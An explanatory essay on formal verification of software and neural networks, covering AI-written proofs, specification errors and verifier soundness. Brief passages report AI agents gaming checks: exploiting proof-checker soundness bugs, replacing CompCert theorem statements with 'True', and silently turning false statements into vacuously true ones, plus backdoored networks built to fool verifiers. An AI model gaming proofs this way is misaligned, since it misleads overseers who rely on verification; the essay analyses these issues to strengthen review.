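Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published a simple explanation the year before. Some inputs are harder than others, and hard inputs tend to defeat everyone. Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen programmer's program fails on a given input. Even if the programmers never communicate, the chance that two programs both fail on a random input is the average of θ², and

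average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term on the right is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The variance is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others, so two programs will then fail together more often than the first term alone implies.

The formula also shows how much shared blind spots can reduce the benefit of adding code reviewers. Suppose 1% of mistakes are so subtle that each reviewer misses them half the time, and every reviewer catches all the others. One reviewer misses 0.5% of the mistakes. Two reviewers together miss 0.25%, a hundred times the 0.0025% they would miss if their errors were independent, and each further reviewer only halves what remains. Extra proof checkers can also find the same cases hard.

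Adding a method that has different weaknesses therefore helps more than adding another reviewer of the same kind. After Tokeneer had been through proof, code review and a simulated year of use, other researchers built their own model of it from its requirements and used the model to generate tests. They found nine odd behaviours. In one, the door stayed unlocked for a set time after an authorised person went in, so the next person could follow even if the system refused that person's card. The researchers thought such accidents unlikely and still considered the system secure.

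### Components that may be perfect

Bev Littlewood and John Rushby found a way to combine two components without assuming that their failures are independent. In a 2012 article they considered systems such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor, in which a complicated component A and a simple component B both monitor for danger and either can act. They called B "possibly perfect". A perfect component never fails, however long people use it. Engineers may think B is perfect because it is simple and they have proved it correct, but they can't be sure.

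The system fails only if A and B both fail on the same emergency. A perfect B never fails, so B must be imperfect for this to happen. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does. Then

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

Multiplying is valid here because B either has a fault or doesn't before any emergency occurs. If we already know A's failure rate, learning that B has a fault doesn't change the chance that A fails in the next emergency. Hard cases no longer matter because the formula already assumes that an imperfect B behaves as badly as possible in them.

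Suppose tests show that A fails in one emergency out of 10,000, and experts put the chance that B is imperfect at 1%. The chance that the system fails in an emergency is then at most one in a million. Confirming that directly would take about three million tests without a failure, but 30,000 are enough to support the failure rate for A. Proof supports the separate claim that B never fails.

In practice the engineers don't know either number exactly, and the same doubt can affect both. If both teams worked from a specification that describes the danger wrongly, A and B could fail together every time. Littlewood and Rushby set aside a probability *c* for such shared problems, and assume that the system certainly fails if one exists:

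P(both fail) ≤ *c* + (1 − *c*) × P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

If *c* is one in a thousand, the bound rises from one in a million to slightly more than one in a thousand. Improving A or B would then barely lower the bound, and engineers would do better to test the specification. Component B can also do harm by acting when it shouldn't, for example by shutting down a reactor that is running normally. Littlewood and Rushby treat that risk separately.

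The 1% is the weakest number in the example. The 3/*n* rule applies to products as well as to tests, so showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of verified products are imperfect would take about 300 similar products with no failures. Only a few have been studied well, and Tokeneer, CompCert and seL4 have all turned out to be imperfect as complete products. Their records are much better for the code and properties that the proofs covered, so 1% is easier to defend for a component with almost nothing outside its proof, though it is still based on expert judgement rather than measurement.

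## What changes when AI writes the code and the proofs?

Language models write code quickly and make mistakes that are hard to predict, so they are a hard test of whether an unreliable author can produce something reliable. The three-term bound suggests that this is possible, because it doesn't depend on the author's competence. Kleppmann (2025) argued similarly in *Prediction* that if a model writes a nonsensical proof, the checker rejects it and the model tries again. He expected AI to make proofs much cheaper, and said he would prefer AI-written code with a proof to handwritten code.

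Kleppmann also thought it "virtually impossible" to get an invalid proof past the checker. That view looks too confident after the soundness bugs that AI systems exploited in 2026.

In *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, Gavran (2026) attributes engineers' new interest in verification mainly to AI coding. When an agent writes a program, people understand it less well and need another reason to trust it. These agents also make proofs easier to write.

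### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

The largest trial so far started from existing tests in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes widely used open-source libraries. Each test is a small program, or entry point, that passes a string of bytes to a library, such as an image decoder. The fuzzer runs the test on a great many inputs and reports any crash.

In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), researchers from Anthropic and the verification company Theorem described how Claude proved security properties of 123 of these libraries. They worked roughly as follows:

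1. They compiled a library and one of its fuzz tests into machine code for RISC-V.
2. They turned the test into a theorem in Rocq. It states that, for every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.
3. Claude wrote a proof, which Rocq accepted or rejected.
4. If a bug made the theorem false, Claude repaired the code.

An assertion is a check inside a program that stops it if some condition is false. With assertions, a fuzz test can detect more than crashes. For example, a test can compress its input, decompress the result and assert that it matches the original. The theorem covers that property too. The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer could try only a tiny fraction of them.

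Claude proved such theorems for 239 entry points in a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs came to about 180 million lines, as the Russian technology site OpenNET reported in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. Reading all 180 million lines at one line per second would take a person about 25 working years.

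Claude also found and repaired hundreds of bugs that fuzzing, or testing with random inputs, had missed. One bug let libexpat, a library for reading XML files, write past the end of its reserved memory on certain inputs. As with TimSort, attempts to prove the code correct exposed these bugs. Anthropic says that some had escaped detection for years, which is good evidence that proof adds something to random testing.

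In two cases, Anthropic and Theorem checked for more than crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression library follows the published standard for the format. The researchers also used AI to write an interpreter for part of the Python language, along with a proof that it follows a formal description of Python's behavior. To test whether that description was right, they compared the interpreter with CPython, the standard version of Python, on more than 1.7 million random programs. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, leaving roughly 850 disagreements, which OpenNET says were known edge cases.

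### What a no-crash theorem leaves out

The 239 theorems have a narrower scope than "123 verified libraries" would suggest:

| Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|
| The chosen entry points | Other ways of using the same library |
| Inputs under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| Crashes, memory errors and failed assertions | Wrong answers that no assertion checks for |
| One thread of execution | Several threads running at once |
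| Programs with all library code built in | Programs that load libraries when they start |
| RISC-V machine code | The same library compiled for other processors |
| A model of Linux with a fixed amount of memory | Real systems that behave differently, including faulty hardware |

A library that checks passwords could accept an empty one without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines a logic bug as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how software should work, and notes that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. A proof that a program never crashes usually misses them for the same reason.

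Claude's repairs raise a related problem, because a careless repair might prevent a crash by making a library reject files it should accept, and the theorem about the repaired library would still be true. People therefore need to review and test the repairs in the ordinary way. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for entry points whose code needed no changes, which avoid this problem. It is also publishing the specifications for the entry points that Claude could not prove.

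The proofs also cover only RISC-V machine code, and the researchers acknowledged that "most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM". A mistake in a library's source code will usually affect every processor type, so a proof for RISC-V is still evidence about the x86 version. But it doesn't rule out mistakes introduced by the x86 compiler or in code written specifically for x86.

### Proofs about the machines people use

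*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes an attempt to close part of this gap. Zellic, a security company, and its partner V12 used AI models and human experts to build a Lean model of an ordinary 64-bit x86 processor running a program under Linux. They began in mid-September 2026 and published their first complete proof at the end of October.

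The proof covers a program built with glibc, the C library that most Linux systems use. Even a simple glibc program runs a lot of complicated code before it reaches `main`, where the programmer's own code begins. For example, glibc compares pieces of text during startup, using 316 highly optimised instructions, including 45 jumps, on the processor that Zellic chose. musl, the simpler library in Anthropic's study, uses 14 instructions on RISC-V.

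Zellic's theorem states that every run that reaches `main` ends in a specified way. The program may still crash before that point, but the theorem limits what it can do before crashing, such as what it can print. The theorem also assumes one particular processor model, that Linux never refuses a request for memory, and that nothing outside the program interferes with it. Leip lists these conditions, but a reader told only that the proof was "end to end" would probably not guess them.

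Google DeepMind chose a more demanding goal. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved security properties of the 64-bit Arm machine code for libsignal, the main implementation of the Signal messaging protocol. The properties include forward secrecy (someone who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages) and post-compromise security (a conversation can become secret again after keys are stolen).

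The proofs connect these properties to libsignal's unmodified code, whereas earlier proofs about security protocols often covered an altered protocol, as with WireGuard, or separate parts of one, as with WPA2. People guided the agent that wrote the specifications. Other agents then searched for proofs on their own, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean verified it against the approved specification.

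The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, but people still have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor. That is only one line for every 250 lines of proof, but it is still a lot to read, at three times the length of seL4's C code. At the median error rate for published software, those lines would contain about 110 mistakes. Many would probably be harmless or would make a proof fail, and engineers can test a description of a processor against a real one.

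### Why specifications become the bottleneck

Suppose a team spends 100 days on a program's proofs and 10 on its specification. If AI cuts the time for the proofs to one day, the total falls from 110 days to 11, and the specification's share rises from 9% to 91%. Eliminating the proof work entirely would save only one more day. Teams will also want to verify more programs once verification takes less time, and most programs need their own specification.

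The human work needed for proofs seems to be falling sharply. Category's *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a Rocq proof about a blockchain that took four person-weeks in July 2025. Category now expects agents to do almost all such work. Benchmark results have also improved quickly. CLEVER, a 161-problem benchmark released in 2025, requires a model to write a specification that matches a hidden one, then a program with a proof that it meets the specification. Every method its developers tried at the time struggled, according to *May June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI*.

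Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* gives more recent scores on two other benchmarks. VERINA consists of short programming problems, and VeriSoftBench has 100 tasks from real software:

| System | VERINA | VeriSoftBench |
|---|---|---|
| Aleph, from Logical Intelligence | 100% | 94% |
| Aristotle, from Harmonic | 96.8% | 69% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, from Google | Not given | 65% |

VERINA is therefore no longer hard for the best provers. But some of its specifications are wrong, so a perfect score doesn't show that every program matches the English description of its problem.

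### When a model writes the specification

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, collect evidence on what happens when AI models translate informal descriptions into formal ones. They work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells verification services. One of their examples, from a benchmark called FaithformBench, starts with a deliberately false statement:

If 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51.

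If 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. A model called Kimina translated the statement into Lean but made *x* a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on). No natural number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, so the translated statement is vacuously true, and Lean would accept a proof of it whatever answer it gave.

FaithformBench found this kind of silent correction in every specially trained translation model it tested. It was worst in the models that were best at translating true statements. Such a model could hide a bug like TimSort's by changing the false claim that the program never runs out of space into a slightly different, true one.

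How often models mistranslate depends heavily on the task. The measurements below use different standards, so they are only roughly comparable:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Specifications for VERINA's short problems | Genuine errors in 2.6% |
| Graduate-level mathematics in Lean | 89.5% compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful |
| Models of real distributed systems | Nearly 100% correct in form, but about 46% matched the code |

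In the second case, at least 29 of every 100 attempts produced a statement that Lean could read but that meant something else.

etcd, a widely used database, keeps its copies in agreement with a protocol called Raft. When researchers asked Claude to describe how etcd does this, it returned essentially the description in the appendix of the original Raft paper. That description passed every automatic check but had little to do with etcd's own code. In a description of ZooKeeper, another distributed system, the model kept old votes that the real program overwrites. A proof about either description could be valid and still tell people very little about the software.

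Models also have an incentive to write weak specifications if their training rewards completed proofs, because weakening the statement is often easier than repairing the program. For example, the agents that translated CompCert into Lean at first replaced many theorem statements with "True".

### One specification for many tasks

People can save a lot of reviewing if one specification covers a whole class of tasks. Anthropic and Theorem partly did this by proving the same general property about all 239 entry points. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes a stricter version, in which AI models translated all 1,276 statements in the textbook *Logical Foundations* from Rocq into Lean.

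A translation is correct if it means the same as the original, whatever the original says. Theorem Labs therefore built a program, rocq-dove, that generates a specification for each translation automatically:

1. rocq-dove reads a Rocq statement and produces a theorem that any correct translation must satisfy.
2. An AI model translates the statement into Lean.
3. Another tool converts the Lean version back into Rocq.
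4. The model proves that this version is equivalent to the original.
5. rocq-dove checks that the proof is valid, proves the required theorem and relies on no unsupported assumptions.

Two types of data are equivalent if each can be converted into the other and back without losing anything. For statements, rocq-dove also requires their parts to correspond. Otherwise, any two true statements would be equivalent, such as 1 = 1 and 2 = 2, and "True" would count as a correct translation of "my C++ compiler is correct".

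The models translated 1,237 of the statements, or 97%, without help. The other 39 depended on six very hard ones, which people solved in about 15 hours. Theorem Labs estimates that people would have needed about 2.75 years to do everything by hand. The 15 hours don't include building rocq-dove, but its developers can reuse it on other Rocq code.

The work had to be split up. When a model had to translate a statement together with the earlier statements that statement depended on, it never succeeded with more than nine at once. It did much better when it could take finished translations as given. Proof-checking made this safe because it caught mistakes in one translation before they could affect the next.

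Theorem Labs expects the same approach to work for optimising or reorganising a program, where the old version shows what the new one should do. It helps less with a new feature, which has no earlier version to match. It also preserves mistakes, so if an old pension system pays people the wrong amount, a verified translation will too.

### Reviewing a statement whose proof nobody can read

The easiest case is a theorem with a simple statement. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude proved Fermat's theorem in Lean in 11 days, along with 29,500 intermediate theorems. Nobody could read the whole proof, but the theorem only states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Readers have to check that statement and Lean's definitions of numbers, addition and powers, which many other people already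 use.

Theorems about software can look just as simple. "The program exits normally" is short, but its meaning depends on long definitions of the processor and of Linux. A reviewer has to trace those definitions back to concepts they already know. This can take even an expert about a week, as it did with seL4's main theorem.

Reviewers can make this work easier in several ways:

- They can approve the statement before the AI starts on the proof, and have a separate tool confirm that the finished proof is of the same statement and adds no axioms. This would have caught the replaced statements in the Lean version of CompCert.
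- They can demand an example that satisfies all of a theorem's assumptions. Nobody could have supplied one for 3^*x* = 5 in the natural numbers.
- They can run a formal model and the real program on the same random inputs and compare the results, as Anthropic and Theorem did with Python. Tolmach and Klaus recommend this as a cheap way to catch mistranslations, though it can't prove that there are none.
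- They can translate the program into the proof assistant with a fixed set of rules instead of a language model. If a rule is wrong, correcting it repairs every translation that used it.

Reading a random sample of statements helps only when mistakes are common. Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 statements and 10 are wrong. A reviewer who reads 50 at random has about a 60% chance of missing all 10. If 300 are wrong, the reviewer will almost certainly find at least one.

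Asking another AI model to judge the specifications takes less work than reading them, but in one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, AI judges missed a quarter of the failures in AI-written specifications.

### Routine verification or false confidence?

People who expect verification to become routine can point to its fast-growing use. By June 2026, more than 9,000 software projects on GitHub depended on Lean, according to its developers (2026). Some tools need hardly any human work. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes an automated system that studies a program, decides what to prove about it, and writes the specifications and proofs. Applied to three existing programs, it produced more than 1,200 theorems and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot.

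The bugs are stronger evidence of Lean Squad's value than the theorems. An engineer can confirm a bug by running the autopilot, even if the AI's formal description was partly wrong. Judging the theorems would require reading them, and some might be trivial. Tolmach and Klaus make a similar distinction about work by Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who had Claude formalise one of the company's software tools and got 16 sets of repairs from a couple of short prompts. They call this an excellent way to find bugs, but say it does not yet answer "is this code correct?"

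Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, worries about how people will interpret the many new proofs. When verifying a program took years, specialists staked their reputations on the result, other experts reviewed it, and people built further verified systems on top of it. Readers could therefore reasonably assume that CompCert's main theorem, for example, was not trivial. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified software" by a thousand, far more than anyone can review in this way. He wants people to stop using that phrase and instead name the properties they have proved.

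Keles is nevertheless optimistic about verification, and Tolmach and Klaus think AI has brought much larger programs within reach. So the two camps agree on a good deal. They differ mainly on how much a proof is worth when nobody has read its specification. The answer depends partly on what people do with it. Suppose a program has 20 defects, of which 8 can cause crashes and 12 give wrong answers, and ordinary testing would catch three quarters of each kind:

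| What the team does | Defects left |
|---|---|
| Tests the program | 5 |
| Proves that it never crashes, and skips the tests | 12 |
| Does both | 3 |

In this hypothetical case, the proof improves the program if the team keeps testing, but the program ends up worse if they stop testing because it is called "verified".

Keles also doubts that proofs will ever cover all kinds of software equally well. He compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. Engineers can describe precisely what an engine or a database should do, but whether a seat or an interface is good depends largely on the people who use it. AI can make it much easier to prove properties of an interface without making it clearer which properties are worth proving.

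## What can be proved about a trained neural network?

Compilers and operating-system kernels consist of instructions that a person, or lately an AI system, wrote for each case. A learned system's behaviour comes from its parameters, which are numbers that a training program adjusts until the system does well on examples. The code that runs it is short and general, so a network that looks for tumours in X-rays and one that recognises road signs may run on the same few hundred lines. Those lines multiply inputs by parameters, add the results and apply a simple function. Engineers could prove them correct and still not know whether the network can recognise a tumour.

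*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) describes a cryptographic method that lets a company prove it ran a stated language model correctly on a given input. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports such proofs for Llama-2-70B, but they cover only a sample of the model's layers. As with SP1, each proof concerns a single run. It can assure customers that they got the model they paid for, but the model's answer may still be wrong or dangerous. Wang explicitly excludes attacks that use misleading inputs.

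To prove something about behaviour, researchers treat the parameters as part of the program. With its parameters fixed, a network is one very long formula *f*, and a specification can take the form

for every input *x* in a region *X*, the output *f*(*x*) has the property ψ

### Local robustness

The property that researchers study most is local robustness. A classifier is locally robust at an input *x*₀ if no input within a set distance ε of it gets a different answer:

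if |*x*ᵢ − *x*₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every *i*, then *f* puts *x* in the same class as *x*₀

Ordinary networks often lack this property. An attacker can make a classifier give a different answer by changing an image too slightly for people to notice. Testing can't rule this out because there are too many possible changes to try. Even if each of the 3,072 colour values in a small image may change by at most 2 out of 255, there are about 10^2147 possible images.

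A classifier usually gives each class a score and picks the highest. To prove local robustness, a verifier shows that the chosen class's score stays above every other class's score throughout the region of inputs being checked. The proof doesn't show that the chosen class is correct, and local robustness is at best part of what people want from a classifier.

### Two ways to bound an output

Consider a tiny network with inputs *x* and *y* and the output

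ReLU(*x* − *y*) − ReLU(*x* + *y*)

Many networks use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. Suppose *x* is between 0.9 and 1.1, *y* is between −0.1 and 0.1, and engineers want to prove that the output stays below 0.3.

The simplest method carries the lowest and highest possible values through each step:

1. *x* − *y* lies between 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and 1.1 + 0.1 = 1.2.
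2. *x* + *y* also lies between 0.8 and 1.2.
3. Both are positive, so ReLU doesn't change them.
4. The output lies between 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4 and 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4.

This is true but too weak to prove the property. An output of 0.4 would require *x* to be 1.1 in one half of the formula and 0.9 in the other. A better method keeps the variables until the end:

(*x* − *y*) − (*x* + *y*) = −2*y*

This lies between −0.2 and 0.2, which is the exact range and proves that the output stays below 0.3.

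Neither method excludes an output that the network can produce, so both are sound. When a proof fails, the property may be false or the bounds may be too loose.

Interval bounds get much worse in deeper networks, because each layer starts from the exaggerated ranges of the one before. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) measured this when they used interval bounds for some intermediate steps of a better method. The final bounds hardly changed for a network with two layers of 256 neurons, but they moved by up to 5.6 with four layers and by nearly 800 with six.

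### Splitting a proof into cases

ReLU was easy to handle above because its inputs were always positive. If *x* lies between 0 and 0.2 instead, *x* − *y* and *x* + *y* both lie between −0.1 and 0.3, and either may be negative. A widely used method called CROWN then encloses ReLU between two straight lines. Writing *a* for *x* − *y* and *b* for *x* + *y*, it can use

ReLU(*a*) ≤ 0.75*a* + 0.075

ReLU(*b*) ≥ λ*b*, for any λ from 0 to 1

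The output is therefore at most 0.75*a* + 0.075 − λ*b*. Setting λ to 0 gives an upper bound of 0.3. Setting λ to 0.75 makes *x* cancel out and gives 0.225. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for good values of λ automatically, but in this example no value gives a bound below 0.225. The true maximum is 0.2, so these lines are too loose to prove that the output stays below 0.21.

Branch-and-bound solves this by splitting the problem into cases:

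- If *a* is 0 or more, ReLU(*a*) is exactly *a*. Since ReLU(*b*) is never less than *b*, the output is at most *a* − *b* = −2*y*, which is at most 0.2.
- If *a* is negative, ReLU(*a*) is 0, so the output is 0 or less.

The property holds in every case, so it is proved. In a larger network, the verifier keeps splitting any case it can't settle until it finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time.

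Each ReLU whose input may have either sign can double the number of cases, so 300 of them could produce 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90. Good bounds usually settle most cases long before the number gets that high. But verifying a network is NP-complete, so a method that was fast on every network could also be used to solve thousands of other problems quickly, and nobody has found a fast method for any of those. A network can encode a logic puzzle so that verifying the network solves the puzzle.

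How hard a network is to verify also depends on how it computes its answer. A tool called ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify, because more of its neurons can switch on or off within the input region being checked.

### Aircraft that avoid each other

The best-known early success involved ACAS Xu, a prototype system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. It uses 45 networks, each with 300 neurons. Each network has five inputs, which describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, and five possible pieces of advice. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified properties of these networks, which were about ten times as large as any that earlier methods could handle.

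Their program, also called Reluplex, put off splitting for as long as possible:

1. It treats each neuron's input and output as separate variables and temporarily ignores the ReLU rule that connects them.
2. It looks for values that satisfy the network's linear equations and break the property.
3. If there are none, the property holds, since adding the ReLU rules could only rule out more values.
4. If it finds some, it checks them against the ReLU rules and adjusts any pair that breaks its rule.
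5. If a pair keeps causing trouble, it splits that neuron into its two cases.

Many neurons never need splitting. Even so, some of the ACAS Xu proofs took days, and others never finished.

Verifiers have improved greatly since then. In 2026, three verifiers each settled all 186 standard questions about these networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. They proved that the property held in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47.

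### The 2026 competition

These results come from VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94%. It proved 1,982 properties and disproved 1,182. Its results varied widely between sets of questions:

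| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Disproved | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller for a small drone | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Image classifiers for 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

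Most of the questions about images concern local robustness, which is about how a network behaves in a small region around one input. Other questions are closer to ordinary engineering requirements, such as whether a controller keeps a drone stable. Some properties cover every state a system can be in, but the networks for these have only a few thousand parameters and at most six inputs.

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16 is about 2,000 times as large as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN settled every question about it. Some of those questions allowed only a single pixel to change, which fixes whether most neurons are on or off. The people who chose the transformer questions had removed those that a basic method could prove, so the 61.5% that α,β-CROWN settled makes these networks look harder to verify than they would on randomly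 chosen images.

The sentence classifiers answer safety-related questions, such as whether a user is asking if a chatbot is human. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network classifies the result. The verifier takes the smallest box that contains the numbers for several paraphrases of one sentence, and tries to prove that the network labels every point in it correctly. It found counterexamples for 61% of the boxes. Many points in a box may not correspond to any sentence, so these counterexamples aren't necessarily mistakes that a user could trigger. No proof covered the language model that produced the numbers.

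Certified accuracy is a more useful figure for image classifiers. It is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves local robustness. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained networks to be easy to verify and tested each on 10,000 images. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, one network classified 83.5% correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66.0% when each colour value could change by up to 2 out of 255. Verification ran out of time on a further 6.6%, and the remaining correctly classified images, about 11% of the total, had counterexamples nearby. With changes of up to 8 out of 255, a network of the same design classified 57.2% correctly and had a certified accuracy of 35.5%. Ordinary networks classify well over 95% of these images correctly, so people who want proofs currently have to accept a much less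 accurate classifier.

### Verifiers that give wrong answers

Eight of the 13 programs in the competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Agate accounts for 955 of these cases, largely because of a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94 and nnenum 58. Even α,β-CROWN had one, on a set of questions with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Invalid counterexamples do less harm than false proofs, since anyone can detect them by running the network.

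Vibecheck came second and had no wrong answers. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University made it in two months, using Anthropic's Claude Code to write the program.

A wrong proof can escape notice. In a competition between verification programs, ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions about vision transformers, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. Questions with easily found counterexamples had already been removed, so the other programs had little chance of disproving a false claim. ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition and settled only a quarter of the questions about image classifiers with 100 classes. Its vision transformer proofs may be right, but the competition results give little reason to rely on them.

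### Proofs about numbers that computers round

Many verifiers reason about a network as if it calculated with exact real numbers. Computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of digits, and round after each operation. The order of operations can then affect the result. With ordinary 32-bit numbers,

(1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 = 0

1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) = 1

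In the upper line, the computer rounds 100,000,001 to 100,000,000 and loses the 1.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard used rounding errors to find inputs that showed two verifiers to be unsound. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori and colleagues designed a network to exploit such errors. They added a few neurons that hid a backdoor, and a verifier declared the network robust even though a trigger could change its answers.

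A careful verifier can allow for its own rounding errors and produce bounds that are correct for exact arithmetic. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue that these bounds can still fail for the network people use, because that network does its own rounding. They built networks that detect the order or precision of a particular machine's calculations and behave differently on that machine. The result of a sum like those above could switch such a hidden behaviour on or off. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable.

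Most networks contain no such trap, and ordinary rounding errors matter only when a score is very close to the limit. But a supplier who wants a network to pass verification has a reason to build in a trap, much as a prover may have a reason to look for a soundness bug in Lean.

The competition's organisers also had to deal with rounding. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that broke a rule by a small margin, so one program could prove a property while another "disproved" it, and both could count as right. In 2026 they required a counterexample to lie exactly within the permitted region, and they ran the network on it with one fixed version of the software. If the output missed the required value by no more than 0.0001, the program still got its points, but its counterexample could not overrule another program's proof.

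### Verifiers that produce proofs

One remedy is to apply the de Bruijn criterion to verifiers, so that each writes out a proof for a small, separate program to check. Take the case in the worked example where *a* is 0 or more, and suppose that the output could reach 0.21. The verifier would supply the chain

0.21 ≤ output ≤ *a* − *b* = −2*y* ≤ 0.2

This implies that 0.21 is no greater than 0.2, which is false, so the output can't reach 0.21. For a real network, the proof is a list of cases, each with a contradiction like this one. The checker only has to confirm that the list covers every case, and then multiply and add exact fractions.

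Ladner and colleagues say that requiring such proofs is a long-term goal for the competition. The requirement would greatly reduce the risk from bugs in verifiers, which is part of the checker's term in the three-term bound. It wouldn't by itself stop the attack by Szász and colleagues, because a perfectly checked proof about exact arithmetic can still be wrong about a machine that rounds. That risk is part of the environment's term, and reducing it requires a proof that covers the rounded operations in every order the machine might use. Szász and colleagues argue that such a proof takes far more computation.

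### How much of a language model can verifiers handle?

Language models are harder to verify than most image classifiers, partly because of attention, the part of a transformer that determines how much each word, or token, draws on the others. Attention multiplies uncertain quantities and turns the results into weights that add up to 1. Interval bounds don't preserve how the products depend on the quantities multiplied, or the constraint that the weights add up to 1.

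Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a small example. Suppose a model divides its attention between three tokens, with weights in these ranges:

| Token | Lowest weight | Highest weight |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.4 |

From these ranges alone, A and B could both have a weight of 0.5, so a verifier can't prove that A gets the most attention. But if A and B each had 0.5, nothing would be left for C, whose weight is at least 0.2. Once the verifier requires the weights to add up to 1, B can have at most 0.3, so A always gets the most attention.

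With this and other improvements, Zhang and colleagues analysed the whole of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model with 124 million parameters. They tried to prove that small changes to the numbers that represent the input would not change the model's prediction of the next token. They succeeded for 45 of 50 inputs when they compared the predicted token with only the model's 20 most likely tokens, and for 20 of the 50 when they compared it with the full vocabulary of about 50,000. They knew of no earlier result for a whole model of this size.

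The changes were too small to cover replacing even one token with another. The team estimated them at 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token. The method also estimates one kind of error by sampling, then doubles the estimate for safety. The whole-model results are therefore strong evidence rather than strict proofs, although a search for counterexamples found none.

In the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2, the team checked only which token receives the most attention in one early layer. They certified that this token would stay the same in 41% of cases, while attacks failed to change it in 91%. Checking each input took about 45 minutes. Llama-2-70B, which is no longer a leading model, is about 200 times as large.

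Larger inputs are also harder to cover. There are about 4 × 10^37 possible sequences of just eight GPT-2 tokens, and a proof about a small region around one of them would establish little about the rest. Proving that a model never explains how to make a nerve agent requires a statement about all conversations and a definition of what counts as an explanation.

A statement about a network also has to be true before it can be proved. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) found that replacing one word with a synonym in each of their test sentences changed GPT-2's prediction 21% of the time. Even a better verifier could not prove that such a model is robust to synonyms.

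### Checking what interpretability researchers find

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how a network reaches its answers. If researchers understood a model's mechanism, they might be able to prove things about it without considering every neuron separately. But they usually check their explanations on examples, so they can miss errors that those examples don't reveal, as in ordinary software testing.

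Zhang and colleagues tested a published claim that two of GPT-2's attention heads, components that determine how much weight each word gets, detect repeated names. On 60 sentences with a repeated name, one head showed the expected pattern every time and the other 36 times. The team proved that very small changes to the input would not change the first head's main target in any of the 60 sentences, but could prove this for the second head in only one. These proofs concern the model's first layer and don't depend on sampling.

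Researchers also often study a simpler substitute for part of a model, built so that each active component has a meaning people can name. Ladner and Althoff used verifiers to put upper bounds on how far such substitutes can differ from the real layers when someone replaces words with synonyms. They checked one layer at a time because the verifiers could not yet handle a whole model. In GPT-2, the differences were larger in later layers, and they thought this made the interpretations there close to meaningless.

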